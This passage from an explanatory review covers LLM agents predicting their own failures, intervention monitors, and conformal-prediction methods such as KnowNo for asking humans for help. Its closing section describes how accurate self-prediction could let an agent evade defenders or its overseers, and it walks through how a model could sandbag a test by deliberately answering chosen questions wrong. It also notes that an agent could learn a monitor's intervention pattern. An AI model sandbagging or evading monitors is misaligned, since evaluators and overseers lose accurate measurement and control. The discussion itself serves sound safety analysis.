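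Their monitor was very good at predicting which runs would fail (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, these interventions reduced the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to at most 38.5%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before using such a monitor. That is sensible, but an agent that rarely succeeds will provide few successes to estimate d from.

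For some tasks, it is better to wait until the agent finishes before acting on its confidence. Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's stated confidence on web-search questions. One made the agent reflect during the run when its confidence was low. The other let it finish and restarted the task if its final confidence was low. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three sets of questions. Restarting suits a search, where the agent can discard a wrong answer, but would not suit a task in which the first attempt changes something permanently.

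Newer work measures the effects of interventions more directly. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomly assigns an intervention or no intervention at each eligible decision during a run. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compares interventions across nine benchmarks and four models and finds that none is best in every setting. Using a small labelled pilot to decide which benchmarks needed a stronger model cost less and gave better results than always using that model.

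### Asking for help with a guarantee

The rules so far need a good estimate of success. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can control how often a planner goes wrong even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For example, the paper's system, KnowNo, might be told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

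KnowNo chooses a single action as follows:

1. A language model lists four possible actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, people label the correct option in a few hundred example situations. For a target of 85% and 400 examples, the program finds the highest cut-off that the correct option's probability reached in at least 341 of them.
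3. In a new situation, the program keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both options remain and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 90% and 5%, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts. In situations like the examples used to set the cut-off, the remaining options will include the correct one at least 85% of the time on average. This guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the robot asks more often. In a kitchen task, replacing Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 raised the share of situations needing help from 67% to 86%.

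Applying this guarantee separately to each step would not be enough for a long plan. By the Fréchet bounds described earlier, if each of twenty steps misses the correct option 5% of the time, every run could include a miss.

KnowNo's multi-step version avoids this by calibrating on whole plans. For each example plan, it records the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step. It then sets the cut-off so that this lowest probability passes in the required share of plans, which means that the correct option passes at every step of those plans. It applies the same cut-off at every step of a new plan. The method doesn't multiply probabilities or assume that steps are independent, because the example plans already include any dependence between steps.

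Ren and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, some of which it had not been told. The target was for 75% of plans to be correct. Of 50 plans, 76% were correct, compared with 41% when the robot never asked for help. But the robot relied on help to meet the target, needing it at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

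The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- New tasks come from the same mix as the examples.
- The text given to the model describes the surroundings correctly.
- The robot can carry out the chosen actions.
- The person always gives the right answer when asked.

The kitchen test shows why the third matters. The target was 85% and 87% of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee is also an average. A system could meet an 85% target by succeeding on nearly all easy plans and failing most hard ones, so the figure is not an estimate of any particular plan's chance of success.

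An operator can use the decision threshold to help choose the target success rate. With a loss of 3G, a 75% success rate breaks even before counting the cost of asking. Each additional percentage point is worth 0.04G per plan, so raising the target from 75% to 85% is worthwhile if the extra questions cost less than 0.4G per plan.

Several later systems are designed to reach a chosen level of reliability with less help or at lower cost. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses conformal prediction while training a planner so that the planner needs help less often. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains the agent's decisions and the cut-off together to minimise cost. *CommCP* (2026) extends the idea to messages between robots exploring together.

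*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to complete runs of a web agent. The method generates runs until the set is likely enough to contain a success. A single attempt succeeds about 60% of the time. The method guarantees at least one success in more than 65% of cases with fewer than two attempts on average, and in nearly 80% with more attempts. Another language model judges whether each run succeeded, so its mistakes weaken the guarantee. Someone also has to pick out the successful run, preferably in a simulation, before the agent takes a real action such as booking a hotel.

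*Learn then Bet* (2026) gives guarantees for a monitor that watches an agent and decides when to intervene. The guarantees cover how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily and how reliably it detects problems, but not whether intervening improves the rest of the run. An operator would still need to measure that.

### Would better self-prediction make agents safer?

An agent that can predict its failures can stop before causing damage and ask for help while someone can still act. It can also ask less often when it is likely to succeed, which leaves reviewers more time for difficult cases. These are strong reasons to improve agents' estimates or to build monitors that predict agents' failures.

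Barkan and colleagues point out that the ability to recognise which actions will fail could also make an agent more useful to criminals. In a cyberattack, one failed action may alert the defenders, and an agent with this ability can avoid such actions and wait for a better opportunity. The same applies to an agent that tries to evade its own overseers.

Accurate self-prediction would also help a model deliberately score below its ability on a test (sandbagging). Suppose a model is aiming for 50 correct answers out of 100. It picks 50 questions it predicts it will get right and deliberately answers the rest wrong. If it is overconfident and only 60% of the chosen answers are right, it scores 30. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

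Overconfidence is a poor safeguard, though. It makes agents take bad risks in ordinary work, and some models, such as the Sonnet models, can learn to make better choices after only a few failures. Someone with records of a model's past attempts could also correct its estimates, for example with Platt scaling. The experiments used ordinary coding tasks, so it is still unknown how much an attacker would gain from better self-prediction. Barkan and colleagues propose testing models on tasks that involve trying to get harmful code past a monitor.

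Operators can get some of the benefit without improving the agent's self-knowledge. A separate monitor can estimate the chance of failure and stop the agent without telling it the estimate. This solution is incomplete because an agent that remembers when the monitor stopped it could still learn from the pattern.

A perfectly calibrated agent can also pursue a harmful goal. The decision rule uses whatever values of G and L someone gives it, and those values may leave out people whom the plan affects. If failure causes a loss of G to the operator and 5G to other people, the threshold should be 86%, not the 50% that comes from counting only the operator's loss. Success can also be harmful, and an agent should not delete records it has no permission to touch even if it correctly estimates a 99% chance of success. Operators therefore need to decide which actions an agent may take, and use the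 threshold only for those.
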